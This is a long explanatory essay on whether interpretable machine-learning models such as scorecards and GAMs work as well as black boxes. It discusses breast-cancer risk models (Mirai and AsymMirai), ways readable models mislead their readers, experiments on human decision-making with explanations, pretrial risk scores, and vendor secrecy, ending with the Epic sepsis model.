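One repair is to round each probability to yes or no before the second model uses it. Another is to train the second model on the experts' labels, so that it never learns to use the decimals. Both can reduce accuracy if the list of concepts is incomplete. Ten yes-or-no concepts allow at most 1,024 different predictions. If half the patients with the same combination of concepts have a 70% risk and the rest have a 30% risk, the model predicts a 50% risk for all of them.

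Developers can also add a few unnamed features alongside the concepts, which recovers some accuracy but makes part of the prediction a black box again. A longer list of concepts would help too, and language models can now write one, but someone still has to check that the network detects each concept correctly.

### Breast-cancer risk from mammograms

Mirai is a neural network that predicts a woman's risk of breast cancer over the next one to five years from four mammograms, two of each breast. An image network processes each mammogram, and a more complicated network, a transformer, combines the results. The ASCO Post reports five-year AUCs of 0.75 to 0.82 across seven hospitals.

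In *AsymMirai* (2024), Donnelly, Moffett, Rudin and colleagues investigated what Mirai relies on. They replaced one breast's images with mirror images of the other's, so that the two sides matched exactly. Mirai then consistently predicted a low risk, even when the images showed lesions that needed attention. This suggested Mirai depends heavily on differences between the breasts.

They then built AsymMirai, which keeps Mirai's image network but replaces the transformer with a direct comparison. *Mammo-FM* (Ghosh, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) gives the calculation. For each of the two camera angles, let *Z*<sub>left</sub> and *Z*<sub>right</sub> be the grids of numbers the image network produces, with one side flipped to line up with the other.

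1. Subtract one grid from the other and ignore the signs, which gives *D* = |*Z*<sub>right</sub> − *Z*<sub>left</sub>|.
2. Within a small window around each location, keep the largest difference for each feature. Call this list *M*. Taking the largest value makes the comparison less sensitive to slight misalignment.
3. Compute an asymmetry score ‖*WM*‖ for each window, where *W* is a set of weights learned from data and ‖·‖ is the length of the resulting list.
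4. Take the highest score for each camera angle and average the two.

A radiologist can see the chosen windows as boxes on the mammogram. Each covers 1/25 of the image.

Donnelly and colleagues compared the models on screening mammograms from 16,314 patients at Emory University:

| Years ahead | AsymMirai | Mirai |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

The AsymMirai paper describes the two models' performance as similar and notes that the confidence intervals overlap. But both models scored the same examinations, so the difference can be tested directly, and the paper's own test favours Mirai at every horizon. The two models' scores had a correlation of about 0.70, so asymmetry as AsymMirai measures it accounts for roughly half the variation in Mirai's scores.

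An AUC loss of 0.05 is still small for replacing a transformer with a subtraction and a maximum. The noise theory may explain why the loss is small, since nobody can predict most future cancers from a mammogram. Once a network has extracted good features, a simple final step may therefore lose little accuracy.

### What the boxes on the mammogram show

AsymMirai's boxes reveal some of its mistakes. For one woman who did not develop cancer, the model predicted a high risk because poor positioning had made her breasts look different. In another case, technicians had left an implant out of one view. Mirai gives only a number, but a radiologist who saw AsymMirai's box could discount the score.

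The boxes show where the difference is, but not what it is. Rudin makes a similar complaint about saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced a black box. In one example, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" were nearly the same. AsymMirai's display is more faithful than a saliency map because the score is the difference in the box, but the image network that produces the features is still a black box.

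Faults in that network also affect AsymMirai. For three-year risk, AsymMirai had an AUC of 0.73 for white patients and 0.63 for African American patients, while Mirai had 0.77 and 0.69. Donnelly and colleagues attribute AsymMirai's gap between the two groups to the shared image network's training data, which included few African American patients.

AsymMirai did much better when the box stayed in nearly the same place from one examination to the next. In 183 such patients, the three-year AUC was 0.92. Checking whether the box has moved could therefore help doctors decide when to trust the score. But the 183 came from a group of 549 patients, only five of whom developed cancer, so the figure needs to be confirmed elsewhere.

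Ghosh and colleagues tried to describe the differences in words. They replaced the image network with one trained on mammograms paired with radiologists' reports, then used Shapley values to find which internal features raised the predicted risk and matched those features to sentences in the report. This may tell a radiologist more than a box on the image does, but it is a post-hoc explanation, and the model was meant to be interpretable without one.

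### Results from Sweden

Sun, Thrun and Kampffmeyer (2025), in *VMRA-MaR*, tested both models on Swedish mammograms and found a much larger gap. AsymMirai had an AUC of 0.80 at one year and 0.64 at five, against 0.92 and 0.77 for Mirai. Their table also gives AsymMirai a C-index of 0.81, almost the same as Mirai's 0.82. The C-index is a version of the AUC that accounts for when each cancer appeared. A value of 0.81 is hard to reconcile with AsymMirai's yearly AUCs, so one of these numbers may be wrong.

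Some of Mirai's lead may also come from cancers that were already visible. *STA-Risk* (Zhou, Arefan and colleagues, 2025) used the same Swedish collection but excluded women diagnosed with cancer within six months of the mammogram. Mirai's AUC was then only 0.705 at one year and 0.630 at five. The two teams also selected women differently in other ways, so the exclusion may not explain the whole drop. Zhou and colleagues did not test AsymMirai, so it is unclear how much of Mirai's lead over it would remain.

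Newer black boxes use several years of mammograms. Sun and colleagues' own model, which combines an asymmetry score based on AsymMirai's with a network that tracks changes over time, reached 0.84 at five years. Zhou and colleagues argue that simply subtracting one breast from the other discards important details. Their model keeps the two sides separate and reached 0.694 at five years, against Mirai's 0.630.

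### The cost of leaving out the scan

A hospital that allowed only fully readable models could still predict breast cancer from age, family history and similar facts, but it would have to leave out the raw mammogram. Comparing an interpretable model with a black box on those facts alone would not show this loss, because the data would not include the scan.

The review *Applying artificial intelligence technology to assist with breast cancer diagnosis* describes an earlier study by Yala and colleagues that helps to measure it. They compared four ways of predicting five-year risk:

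| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Tyrer-Cuzick, an established clinical formula | 0.62 |
| Logistic regression on clinical risk factors | 0.67 |
| Neural network on the mammogram | 0.68 |
| Neural network on both | 0.70 |

The image network beat the established formula by 0.06, but beat a logistic regression on clinical risk factors by only 0.01. Adding the mammogram to those risk factors raised the score by about 0.03. In Kaul and colleagues' 2025 comparison, which OncoBriefs (2026) summarises, Mirai also beat the clinical models, with a C-index of 0.71 against their 0.59 to 0.68.

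Other studies report far larger gains. *Artificial Intelligence-Powered Imaging Biomarker Based on Mammography for Breast Cancer Risk Prediction* reports an AUC of 0.81 at five years for an image model, against 0.57 for Tyrer-Cuzick and 0.52 for the Gail model, another clinical formula. Yala and colleagues' results suggest that a simple model fitted to local patients might have done much better than either formula, so such comparisons call for caution.

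Hospitals can use some of the information in a scan without using the whole image. Radiologists already grade breast density by eye, and a scorecard can use that grade, but it captures only part of the information in the image. *Mammography Study Suggests Deep Learning Model Offers More Accurate Risk Stratification* (Hall, 2026) reports that in a study of 67,019 women, Mirai was 18% more accurate than density at predicting cancer within five years. A team can make a similar compromise with text by turning notes into named features, as Rudin's team did with the manhole records.

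A scorecard could also include the image network's output as one line, beside age and family history, much as the loan card uses the credit bureau's risk estimate. Doctors could then see how much the scan added to a patient's estimated risk, but they would have to rely on testing to know whether the network's output was correct.

If a hospital has to show that it needs a black box, as Rudin proposes, it should compare the black box with an interpretable model and let each use any data it can handle. A scorecard that is as accurate as a black box when both use the same ten clinical facts might be less accurate once the black box can also use the mammogram.

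## How a simple, transparent model can mislead its reader

People who read an interpretable model can see how it computes a prediction, but they usually also want to know what causes the outcome, or whether the model treats two groups alike. A scorecard can be accurate, printed in full and added up correctly, and still lead them to the wrong answer to these questions.

### Reading a weight as an effect

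Suppose a lender's model adds 1 percentage point to the risk of default if a borrower has lost a job, and 2 points for each £1,000 of debt. The weight of 1 compares two borrowers with the same debt, only one of whom has lost a job. If people who lose their jobs then borrow £5,000 more on average, job loss raises the risk by an average of 11 points, 1 directly and 10 through the extra debt. The model's predictions are still correct because it counts the debt separately, but a reader who looks only at the weight of 1 could wrongly conclude that losing a job is almost harmless.

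The epidemiologists Daniel Westreich and Sander Greenland named this mistake the "Table 2 fallacy" in 2013, after the table in many medical papers that lists every coefficient from one regression. Researchers choose the control variables to isolate the effect of one exposure, but readers then interpret the coefficients of those variables as effects too.

Readers can make a similar mistake with FICO's loan card. The earlier calculation of the applicant's risk without the recent inquiry, 59.3%, assumes that the credit bureau's estimate stays at 68. If the bureau also counts inquiries and would have given 72 without this one, the applicant would lose another 3 points and the risk would be about 32%.

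Zapata Gonzalez (2026), in *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models for Decision Support*, calls a what-if calculation invalid if it changes one feature but holds fixed the others that depend on it. Zapata Gonzalez proposes drawing a causal graph, with an arrow from each cause to its effects, and fitting a separate readable model for each variable using only its direct causes. The lender would first predict debt from job loss, then default from both. Nobody can confirm that such a graph is exactly right, but others can see its assumptions and dispute them.

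Some models should not be read as causal. Rudin points out that past crimes help predict future ones without causing them. To estimate a feature's effect on one person, she prefers to compare that person with nearly identical people who differ in that feature. Black boxes have the same problem, since a SHAP value for job loss also describes a prediction, not the effect of losing the job.

### The same score with opposite signs

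Two lenders score borrowers by the payments they missed last year:

| | First scorecard | Second scorecard |
|---|---|---|
| Each missed credit-card payment | +1 | −1 |
| Each missed loan payment | +2 | not used |
| Each missed payment of either kind | not used | +2 |

Suppose one scorecard adds 1 point for each missed card payment and 2 for each missed loan payment. A second adds 2 points for each missed payment of either kind and subtracts 1 for each missed card payment. A borrower who missed two card payments and one loan payment gets 2 + 2 = 4 points on the first and 6 − 2 = 4 on the second. Both scorecards give every borrower the same total, so they are equally accurate by any measure. Yet someone who sees the subtraction on the second might conclude that missing a card payment is a good sign, when it raises the total by 1 on both.

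In this example, one feature is the exact sum of two others. More often, features rise and fall together, as income and credit limits do. A program can then shift weight from one to the other with little loss of accuracy, and chance variation in the sample may determine which one gets the negative weight.

The analyst can drop redundant features, or show related ones together and state how a realistic change in someone's record would alter the total. Forbidding implausible signs makes a scorecard look more sensible, but the remaining weights still can't be read as effects. A boosted model can also divide credit between related features more or less arbitrarily, and its reader can't see the division.

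### Equally good models that disagree

GAMs with similar accuracy can show different relationships in the same data, so a reader who treats one model's curves as findings about the world may be misled. In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020) fitted several kinds of GAM to the COMPAS records of 6,172 defendants. An EBM variant that at each step updates the feature that most reduces the error showed no effect of race, while a GAM with smooth curves showed a strong one. The smooth GAM also showed risk rising steeply with length of stay in jail, while a third GAM, which penalises changes in a curve's level, showed no effect of length of stay. Their AUCs were 0.745, 0.743 and 0.742, and each varied by about 0.015 between runs, so accuracy is no basis for believing one over another.

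The researchers saw similar differences in records of intensive-care patients. An EBM's curve for blood pressure dipped near 175, 200 and 225. Doctors use these values as thresholds for treatment, and patients just above them probably did better because they got more aggressive care, as the asthmatics with pneumonia did. The smooth GAM missed these dips and a sharp drop in risk at 332 on a measure of how well the lungs pass oxygen to the blood. Hospitals had often not taken this measurement for healthier patients, and someone had filled the gaps with the average, 332.

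Chang and colleagues recommend GAMs built from trees, such as EBMs, partly because they expose faults like these, but one of their own tests weakens the recommendation. When they replaced the real outcomes with outcomes generated from curves they had chosen, the tree-based GAMs showed a jump at 225 even when the true curve was smooth. A jump may therefore come from the patients, the data preparation, or the fitting method.

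The choice between equally good models also affects individual decisions. When two yes-or-no models disagree about a person, one of them is wrong, so two models that are each wrong about 30% of people could disagree about as many as 60%, though usually far fewer. In *Fairness and Sparsity within Rashomon sets*, Langlade, Ferry and colleagues (2025) used credit-card records from Taiwan to search for scorecards that were almost as accurate as the best but had the largest gap between women and men, in each direction. On average, the scorecard at one extreme predicted default for women 16 percentage points more often than for men, and the one at the other extreme predicted it for men 6 points more often than for women. These figures come from training samples of only 500 people and varied a lot between samples.

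Analysts can show readers several good models and point out what they have in common. Rudin's group measures how much each feature matters across many good models fitted to many resamples of the data. Equally accurate black boxes conflict in the same way, and they are harder to compare because nobody can read them.

### Proxies for race, and arrests that stand for crimes

Transparency does make the direct use of a sensitive feature easy to spot. One of Langlade and colleagues' scorecards gives 5 points for a late payment in each of two particular months and 2 points for being female, and predicts default when the total exceeds 10. A man whose only points come from the two late payments scores 10 and is not predicted to default, but a woman with the same record scores 12 and is.

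Removing sex or race from a model's inputs doesn't prevent it from sorting people by that trait. For example, the three-rule list from Broward County can still sort defendants by race through their prior offences. Chang and colleagues make the same point about GAMs that rely on few features. A nearly flat curve for race may only mean that the model has picked up the pattern through other features, such as postcode.

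Such GAMs may also predict poorly for small groups. On census records about income, the variant EBM's loss was 5% higher than the ordinary EBM's overall, but 19% higher for people whose race was recorded as "other". That group had only 271 people, so the 19% figure is rough.

To find proxies, an organisation has to keep race in its test data, even if the model doesn't use it, and compare predictions and errors between groups. This works equally well for a black box. Chang and colleagues also suggest fitting a GAM that spreads its weight over all the features, because such a model is more likely to reveal a bias in the data.

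Readers can also mistake a model's prediction of arrest for a prediction of crime. Suppose that 40% of the people released in each of two neighbourhoods commit another crime within two years, and that police arrest 60% of these offenders in one neighbourhood and 30% in the other. The arrest rates are then 24% and 12%. An accurate model of arrest will predict twice the risk in the first neighbourhood, although people there are no more likely to commit another crime. Testing on held-out cases will not reveal this, because the outcomes in those cases are also arrests. Counts of prior arrests have the same fault when used as features.

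*Interpretable Machine Learning* acknowledges that biased labels or variables would challenge any method, including GAMs. The easiest remedy is to state plainly what the model predicts. "Chance of being arrested in this county within two years" is harder to misread than "risk of reoffending". The bias remains in the data, but a judge can see from this wording that policing as well as behaviour affects the number.

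### Features that readers don't understand

A reader can follow the arithmetic of a scorecard without knowing what its features mean. *Improving Explanations* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a lender that refuses a loan because the applicant's income is below 40,000 and their "character" is too low. Almost anyone understands the first reason, but the second is useless without a definition of "character".

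Composite indexes and other models' scores, such as the bureau's estimate on the loan card, cause the same problem. If that estimate already reflects recent inquiries, the card counts them twice, and the reader can't tell.

Rossberg and colleagues measure the problem with a questionnaire, the Feature Understandability Scale. People answer eight or nine questions about each feature on a five-point scale. The questions cover what the feature means, how it is measured and how it relates to the outcome, and the average answer is the feature's score. The researchers then picked the ten most predictive features in a dataset, built a model from the five that people understood best, and compared it with a model built from the five most predictive.

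They tried this on data about telephone customers who switch provider and on medical measurements that indicate whether someone smokes, and they report that accuracy stayed high. However, the judgment that the new explanations were clearer was their own, and they have yet to test the explanations on users. The scale also records how well people think they understand a feature, and someone may feel sure about "character" and be wrong. A lender should collect the ratings from applicants, since its own analysts may find the bureau's estimate perfectly clear. A post-hoc explanation of a black box is no clearer than the features it names, so the remedy applies to such explanations too.

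### Whether simplifying a model makes it less fair

Even a reader who understands every line may wrongly assume that a simple rule is a fair one. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018), in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, argue that simplifying a rule can harm a disadvantaged group and make the rule less accurate as well. Their example is a college that stops reading application essays. Suppose it has these 200 applicants and no other information about them:

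| | Strong essay | Weak essay |
|---|---|---|
| Advantaged applicants | 60 | 40 |
| Disadvantaged applicants | 30 | 70 |
| Share who would graduate | 80% | 40% |

If the college ignores the essays, it can only choose at random. With 30 places, it admits about 15 disadvantaged students, and 58% of all admitted students graduate. If it instead admits the 30 disadvantaged applicants with strong essays, 80% graduate. The change improves both efficiency (the average quality of those admitted) and equity (the share who come from the disadvantaged group), as Kleinberg and Mullainathan use the terms.

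They prove that such an improvement exists for every simple rule that sorts people into cells by fixing some features and ignoring the rest, as a small decision tree does, and gives everyone in a cell the cell's average score. For each such rule, some more complex rule is at least as good on both measures for any number of places, and better on both for some number of places.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan's other result is that leaving out information can make group membership useful for prediction. Without the essays, the college can expect 64% of advantaged applicants to graduate and 52% of disadvantaged ones. If it cares only about graduation, it now has a reason to prefer the advantaged group, although membership would not help it predict graduation once it had read the essays. The paper cites a field experiment by Agan and Starr that fits this result. Racial gaps in callbacks grew when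 some American localities barred employers from asking job applicants about criminal records.

The proofs rest on several assumptions:

- Group membership makes no difference to the outcome once all the features are known.
- The better the outcome that a set of features predicts, the more the advantaged group is overrepresented among people who have them. A lower average for the disadvantaged group is not enough, as Kleinberg and Mullainathan show with a counterexample.
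- Every combination of features occurs in both groups, and different sets of people never have exactly the same average outcome by coincidence.

Agarwal (2021), in *Trade-Offs between Fairness and Interpretability in Machine Learning*, proves a similar result without the second assumption, for simple rules that ignore group membership. Agarwal measures fairness by counting mistakes, and gives at least as much weight to those that hurt the disadvantaged group as to other mistakes.

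Neither paper shows that replacing a scorecard with a black box would be fairer. If the college had 90 places and read every essay, it would admit the 60 advantaged and 30 disadvantaged applicants with strong ones, whereas random choice would have admitted about 45 from each group. Kleinberg and Mullainathan give a similar example. The rule that improved both measures picked out strong essays from disadvantaged applicants only. Treating groups differently in this way may be illegal where the groups are races or sexes. Kleinberg and Mullainathan reply that society needs to study such rules to know what it loses by prohibiting them.

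The theorem also doesn't establish how large the improvement is. The gain may be negligible where additional features barely help prediction, as seems true of rearrest. In *Disciplining deliberation*, Fazelpour objects more broadly to reading formal trade-offs in machine learning as direct conflicts between the underlying values.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan left the question open for linear models, and Langlade and colleagues' experiments provide some evidence about scorecards. On the census records, every sufficiently accurate scorecard with fewer than 20 non-zero weights predicted high incomes for men more often than for women, while some longer ones did not. But among people who really had high incomes, even short scorecards could favour women. A stricter limit on length inevitably narrows the range of available scorecards, because any scorecard that meets it also meets a looser one. Ferry,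 Aïvodji and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, a survey of research on fairness, interpretability and privacy, describe an earlier experiment in which the trade-off also depended on the data and on how the researchers measured simplicity.

Leaving out applicants' essays harms the same people whether the model is a black box or a simple rule. Before dropping a feature, an organisation can compare the shorter model with one that keeps the feature, using its actual cut-off, and count how many people each model accepts from each group and how many of its decisions are wrong. If the shorter model turns away good applicants from one group, the organisation can restore the feature or let rejected applicants submit the missing information for a person to consider.

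## Whether people decide better with interpretable models

People may misread an interpretable model and still decide better with it than with a black box. To test whether people decide better, researchers give them the same cases with different displays of a model and compare their answers. They have also run field trials in which judges see a readable risk score in some cases and not in others.

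### Pricing apartments with a visible formula

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 members of the public recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood with help from a linear regression. Some used a version with two features, which added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, and others used a version with eight. Some could see the weights, while others saw only the predicted price. Both versions gave the same rounded price for nearly every apartment, so any difference in people's answers came from the display.

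In the first experiment, participants guessed what the model would predict for each of 12 apartments, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate. People who could see the two-feature formula were much better at guessing the model's prediction. But on ordinary apartments, their own estimates were no closer to the model's than those of people with the eight-feature black box. The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a $50,000 difference. Following the model more closely would have improved participants' estimates, because its predictions were more accurate than theirs.

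The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model badly overpriced. The two extra bathrooms alone added $700,000. Participants who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than those who couldn't. The later experiments changed the procedure to find out why:

| Experiment | Participants | Change in procedure | Effect of visible weights on correcting the mistake |
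|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | None | Harmful |
| 2 | 750 | Prices divided by ten, to match typical American ones | Harmful |
| 3 | 1,000 | People priced every apartment before seeing the model | No significant effect |
| 4 | 800 | No guessing of the model's prediction; half the participants got a warning about odd layouts | Harmful without the warning, no significant effect with it |

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two causes. One is anchoring. In the first two experiments, people's guesses of the model's prediction stayed on the screen while they chose their own price. Those who knew the formula guessed, correctly, that the model would predict a high price, and may then have kept their own price close to that guess. Those with a black box guessed lower because they wrongly assumed that the model would allow for the strange layout.

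The other suggested cause is information overload, in which the weights distract people from the apartment. The fourth experiment supports this, because the harm persisted after the researchers removed the guessing step and disappeared when a message pointed out the layout. Still, "overload" seems a strong word for a formula with two features. People may have checked the arithmetic instead of considering whether a third bathroom would raise the price.

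A lender or hospital could apply these results by flagging unusual cases, asking staff for their own judgement before showing them the model, and hiding the formula until someone asks for it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest all three, but they hadn't tested them in a real workplace, and their participants were laypeople using one kind of model for one task.

### Teachers and property workers

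In *It's Just Not That Simple* (2022), Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues came closer to comparing an interpretable model with an explained black box among people who know the subject. They ran two online surveys, each with 168 participants. People who worked in schools used models that predicted whether a Portuguese student would fail the final year. People who worked in property used models that predicted whether a house near Seattle would sell for at least $645,000.

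Each participant used one interpretable model, either a linear regression or a decision tree, and one random forest, with or without SHAP explanations. They predicted each model's output for one student or house, then named the feature that mattered most to that model overall. On the school data, the random forest and the linear regression were both right 87% of the time.

Bell and colleagues found no significant difference between interpretable models and black boxes on either task in either survey. Participants in both surveys rated the interpretable models as more confusing. Decision trees did worst on the second task. Of the 76 property workers who saw the tree, 30 chose one feature, 24 another and 20 a third, so fewer than 40% were right. Of the 84 who saw the regression, 71 chose the correct feature, as did 75 of the 88 who saw the random forest with SHAP. Many people who saw the tree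 picked the feature at the top or at the end of a branch, although the instructions told them which features mattered most.

Those instructions also weaken the comparison. Everyone, including people given the unexplained random forest, saw a ranking of the features' overall importance, so participants could answer the second question without understanding how the model worked. Some also misread the question and named the feature that mattered most for the particular student or house. Each person gave only one answer for each task and model, so the surveys could have missed a modest advantage for either kind of model. They do show that teachers may misread a tree that is called interpretable.

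How a model is drawn also matters. In *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026), 25 people, from novices to experts, answered questions about models of bicycle rentals. They answered only 34% correctly with a GAM that showed pairs of features as coloured grids, as an EBM does, and 54% with a new design that avoids such grids. Everyone saw the new design first, so the gap may partly reflect fatigue or practice.

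Post-hoc explanations can also help people predict what a model will do, the one benefit that the apartment experiments clearly found for readable models. In *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), LIME raised people's accuracy at predicting a tabular model's output by 11 percentage points, give or take 9. It made no significant difference for a model that classified text.

### Clinicians with a biased model

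Noticing when a model is wrong matters more to a hospital than predicting its output. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states could notice a model's errors. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

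Each clinician first diagnosed two patients unaided. They then diagnosed six more with predictions from a model, which was reasonably accurate for three and deliberately biased for the other three. One biased model, for example, predicted pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older. Half the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw explanations, which were heatmaps highlighting the parts of the X-ray that had most influenced the prediction.

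Unaided, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. Adding the reported changes to that figure gives their accuracy with each model:

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, and the heatmap recovered only about 2 of them. That recovery was not statistically significant, with a confidence interval from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. Heatmaps may help somewhat, but they are very unlikely to restore all the lost accuracy.

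The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the heatmaps clinicians saw for the biased model highlighted irrelevant signs of age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs. Jabbour's explanation is that clinicians have to understand both what the heatmap shows and what it implies about the model.

This result supports Rudin's doubts about explaining black boxes, but it doesn't show that an interpretable model would have done better. In a scorecard, the bias would be written out in a line such as "aged 80 or older: 4 points for pneumonia", and a doctor might notice that much more easily than a bright patch over the ribs. Jabbour and colleagues didn't test such a model, and participants in the apartment experiments overlooked a fault that was printed just as plainly.

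### Whether explanations cause over-reliance

Explanations can increase over-reliance, which means following a model's advice when it is wrong. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes an experiment by Bansal and colleagues with more than 1,500 participants. People who saw an explanation with each recommendation were more likely to accept it, even when it was incorrect, so an explanation can persuade people without helping them judge whether the recommendation is correct.

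Reliable evidence on medical imaging is scarce. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reviewed this research and rated only eight papers, about 16% of those examined, as having a low risk of bias. In one, 97 clinicians surveyed rated heatmap explanations as understandable and trustworthy, but their opinions can't show whether the explanations improved their diagnoses. In another, 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with a model's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw a map of the pixels behind it. Most of the gain came from the prediction, and the map's further 0.8 points were not statistically significant.

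Some studies that favour explanations leave out the cases in which explanations could do harm. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit, but the researchers used only cases in which the advice was correct, so any increase in how often people accepted the advice counted as better decisions.

*Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension* provides stronger counter-evidence from an experiment in which laypeople interpreted radiology reports. In some cases where they and the model had both been wrong, seeing the model's explanation for its answer led them to the right one. Explanations can prompt people to reconsider, though Jabbour's experiment shows that clinicians don't reliably do so.

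### Judges who see a readable score

In courts, the more common problem is that judges disregard the score. The Public Safety Assessment, the published points score with nine inputs, comes with a recommendation on whether to release a defendant without cash bail. In experiments in Wisconsin and Utah, researchers randomly chose the cases in which the judge saw the score.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 cases from Dane County, Wisconsin. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, report 9,855 first arrests from four Utah counties, where judges decide from written files without a hearing. The Utah judges who received the score also saw the value of each input and the criminal history behind it. Both teams calculated the score in every case, so it is possible to compare how often judges' decisions matched its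 recommendation:

| Trial | Judge did not see the score | Judge saw the score |
|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Utah | 42.3% | 48.3% |

In both places, showing the score raised agreement by about six percentage points, so most of the agreement in the right-hand column would have occurred without it. When the recommendation in Utah was to release the defendant, judges still set cash bail in 72% of cases when they could see it, compared with 80% when they couldn't.

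More agreement did not lead to better decisions in Wisconsin. Ben-Michael and colleagues counted a decision as wrong if the judge required cash from someone who would have complied without it, or did not require cash from someone who then missed court or was arrested again. Seeing the score did not significantly change how often judges were wrong. If judges had always followed the recommendation, they would have made more mistakes about missed court dates and new violent crime, mainly by requiring cash from too many people, so at least some of their overrides were sensible.

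The raw figures from Utah can't show whether decisions improved there, because nobody observes what a defendant held on cash bail would have done if released. The two trials show that a readable score changes judges' decisions only slightly, but neither compared it with an opaque score, which might have had more or less influence even with the same recommendations.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed the wider research on judges and risk scores. They found that the scores had modest effects, and that judges often overrode them and showed no sign of over-reliance. Stevenson and Doleac studied Virginia, where judges received a recommendation at sentencing, and found that its influence declined over time. Judges departed from it to impose longer sentences more often when the defendant was Black, which suggests that some overrides reflected bias.

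Angelova and colleagues studied 62 judges and found that some made better decisions than the algorithm when they overrode it. These judges were less likely to release defendants whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or a violent charge against an adult. The less successful judges more often jailed people with an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of whether someone will miss court or offend.

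The better judges seem to have considered relevant facts that the score omits, as Rudin hopes users will. But Angelova and colleagues compared judges with one another rather than readable scores with opaque ones, so their result doesn't show that reading the formula helped the better judges decide.

Judges may resist advice more than the clinicians in Jabbour's experiment did because judges have to answer for real decisions and weigh aims that the score doesn't include, such as punishment at sentencing. The clinicians were diagnosing patients from case vignettes, and respiratory failure is hard to diagnose, so they had more reason to defer to the model.

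### Benefits beyond a single decision

Most of these studies measure one person's response to one case. In *Explainable Machine Learning for Public Policy*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2020) point out that different people need explanations for different purposes, and that researchers have mostly developed explanation methods without a specific user in mind. A judge needs to decide today's case, a developer needs to find faults before release, and a defendant who appeals needs to show that a particular entry changed the score.

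Averages over individual users can hide a large benefit to an institution. Suppose only 1% of the doctors who use a readable model notice that it treats asthma as a good sign. An experiment would probably find no improvement in their decisions. But if 200 doctors use the model and each has an independent 1% chance of noticing, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99<sup>200</sup>, or about 87%. If that doctor reports the fault and someone corrects it, later patients benefit. The same could happen with a black box if doctors notice strange predictions, so the advantage of a readable model depends on how much more often people find faults when they can read it.

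Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues designed the apartment with three bathrooms by reading the regression's weights, which showed at once that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms. Finding such a case in a black box would have taken more analysis. The formula that distracted its users helped the researchers find this flaw because they were examining the model, not trying to price an apartment.

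In experiments, small visible formulas clearly helped people predict a model's output, though decision trees and coloured grids may not. Seeing how a model works led to little or no improvement in individual decisions. The experiments did not measure the benefits to auditors, developers or people who appeal. The evidence for those benefits comes from cases such as the pneumonia model, whose asthma rule doctors recognised as dangerous, and Glenn Rodríguez, who couldn't show that the mistake on his COMPAS form had affected his score.

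Researchers could measure the benefit to people like Rodríguez directly. They could plant errors in some applicants' records, give half the applicants a scorecard and the other half an equally accurate black box with explanations, and count how many in each group find the error and get the decision corrected.

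## Why organisations choose black boxes when simple models suffice

An organisation can end up with a black box without comparing it with an interpretable model. The supplier may earn more by keeping its model secret, and the organisation's analysts may never have learned to build a simpler one.

### What sellers gain from secrecy

Rudin argues that a company that charges for each prediction could lose nearly all its profit if an interpretable model replaced its black box. COMPAS earns licence fees, but a court can apply the three-rule list from Broward County, which predicts about as well, to every defendant for free.

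The seller also rarely suffers when a score is wrong. If a mistyped answer lengthens someone's sentence, that person spends extra years in prison and the seller loses nothing. Rudin thinks this gives designers too little reason to make a model accurate or easy to use correctly.

Rudin's example from outside the courts is BreezoMeter, a company whose model supplied Google with air-quality ratings during the California wildfires of 2018. The model rated the air as good and ideal for outdoor activities when several other models showed dangerous pollution and people were finding ash on their cars. According to Rudin, the US Environmental Protection Agency's free index would have given a reliable result. Outsiders can't find out what went wrong because BreezoMeter's model is secret.

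The episode is good evidence against secrecy but weaker evidence against complexity, since a simple formula with the same inputs might have failed too. Rudin concedes that BreezoMeter might not have developed its technology if it had been required to publish its models. That would be a loss wherever such a company predicts better than the free alternative. She suggests paying developers a lump sum for a model that anyone can then use, but this would not cover maintenance, and medical models can need a lot of it.

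### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, whose software holds patient records at many American hospitals, released a model in 2018 to warn staff of sepsis. Epic's fact sheet listed an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. In 2021, Andrew Wong and others at the University of Michigan measured 0.63, according to *Epic pays hospitals that use its EHR algorithms, report finds* in Becker's Hospital Review. According to a summary from NHLBI, the American heart and lung institute, 2,552 of 38,455 hospital stays involved sepsis, and the model missed 1,709 of these while raising alerts in 18% of all stays. Only about one alert in eight was therefore correct.

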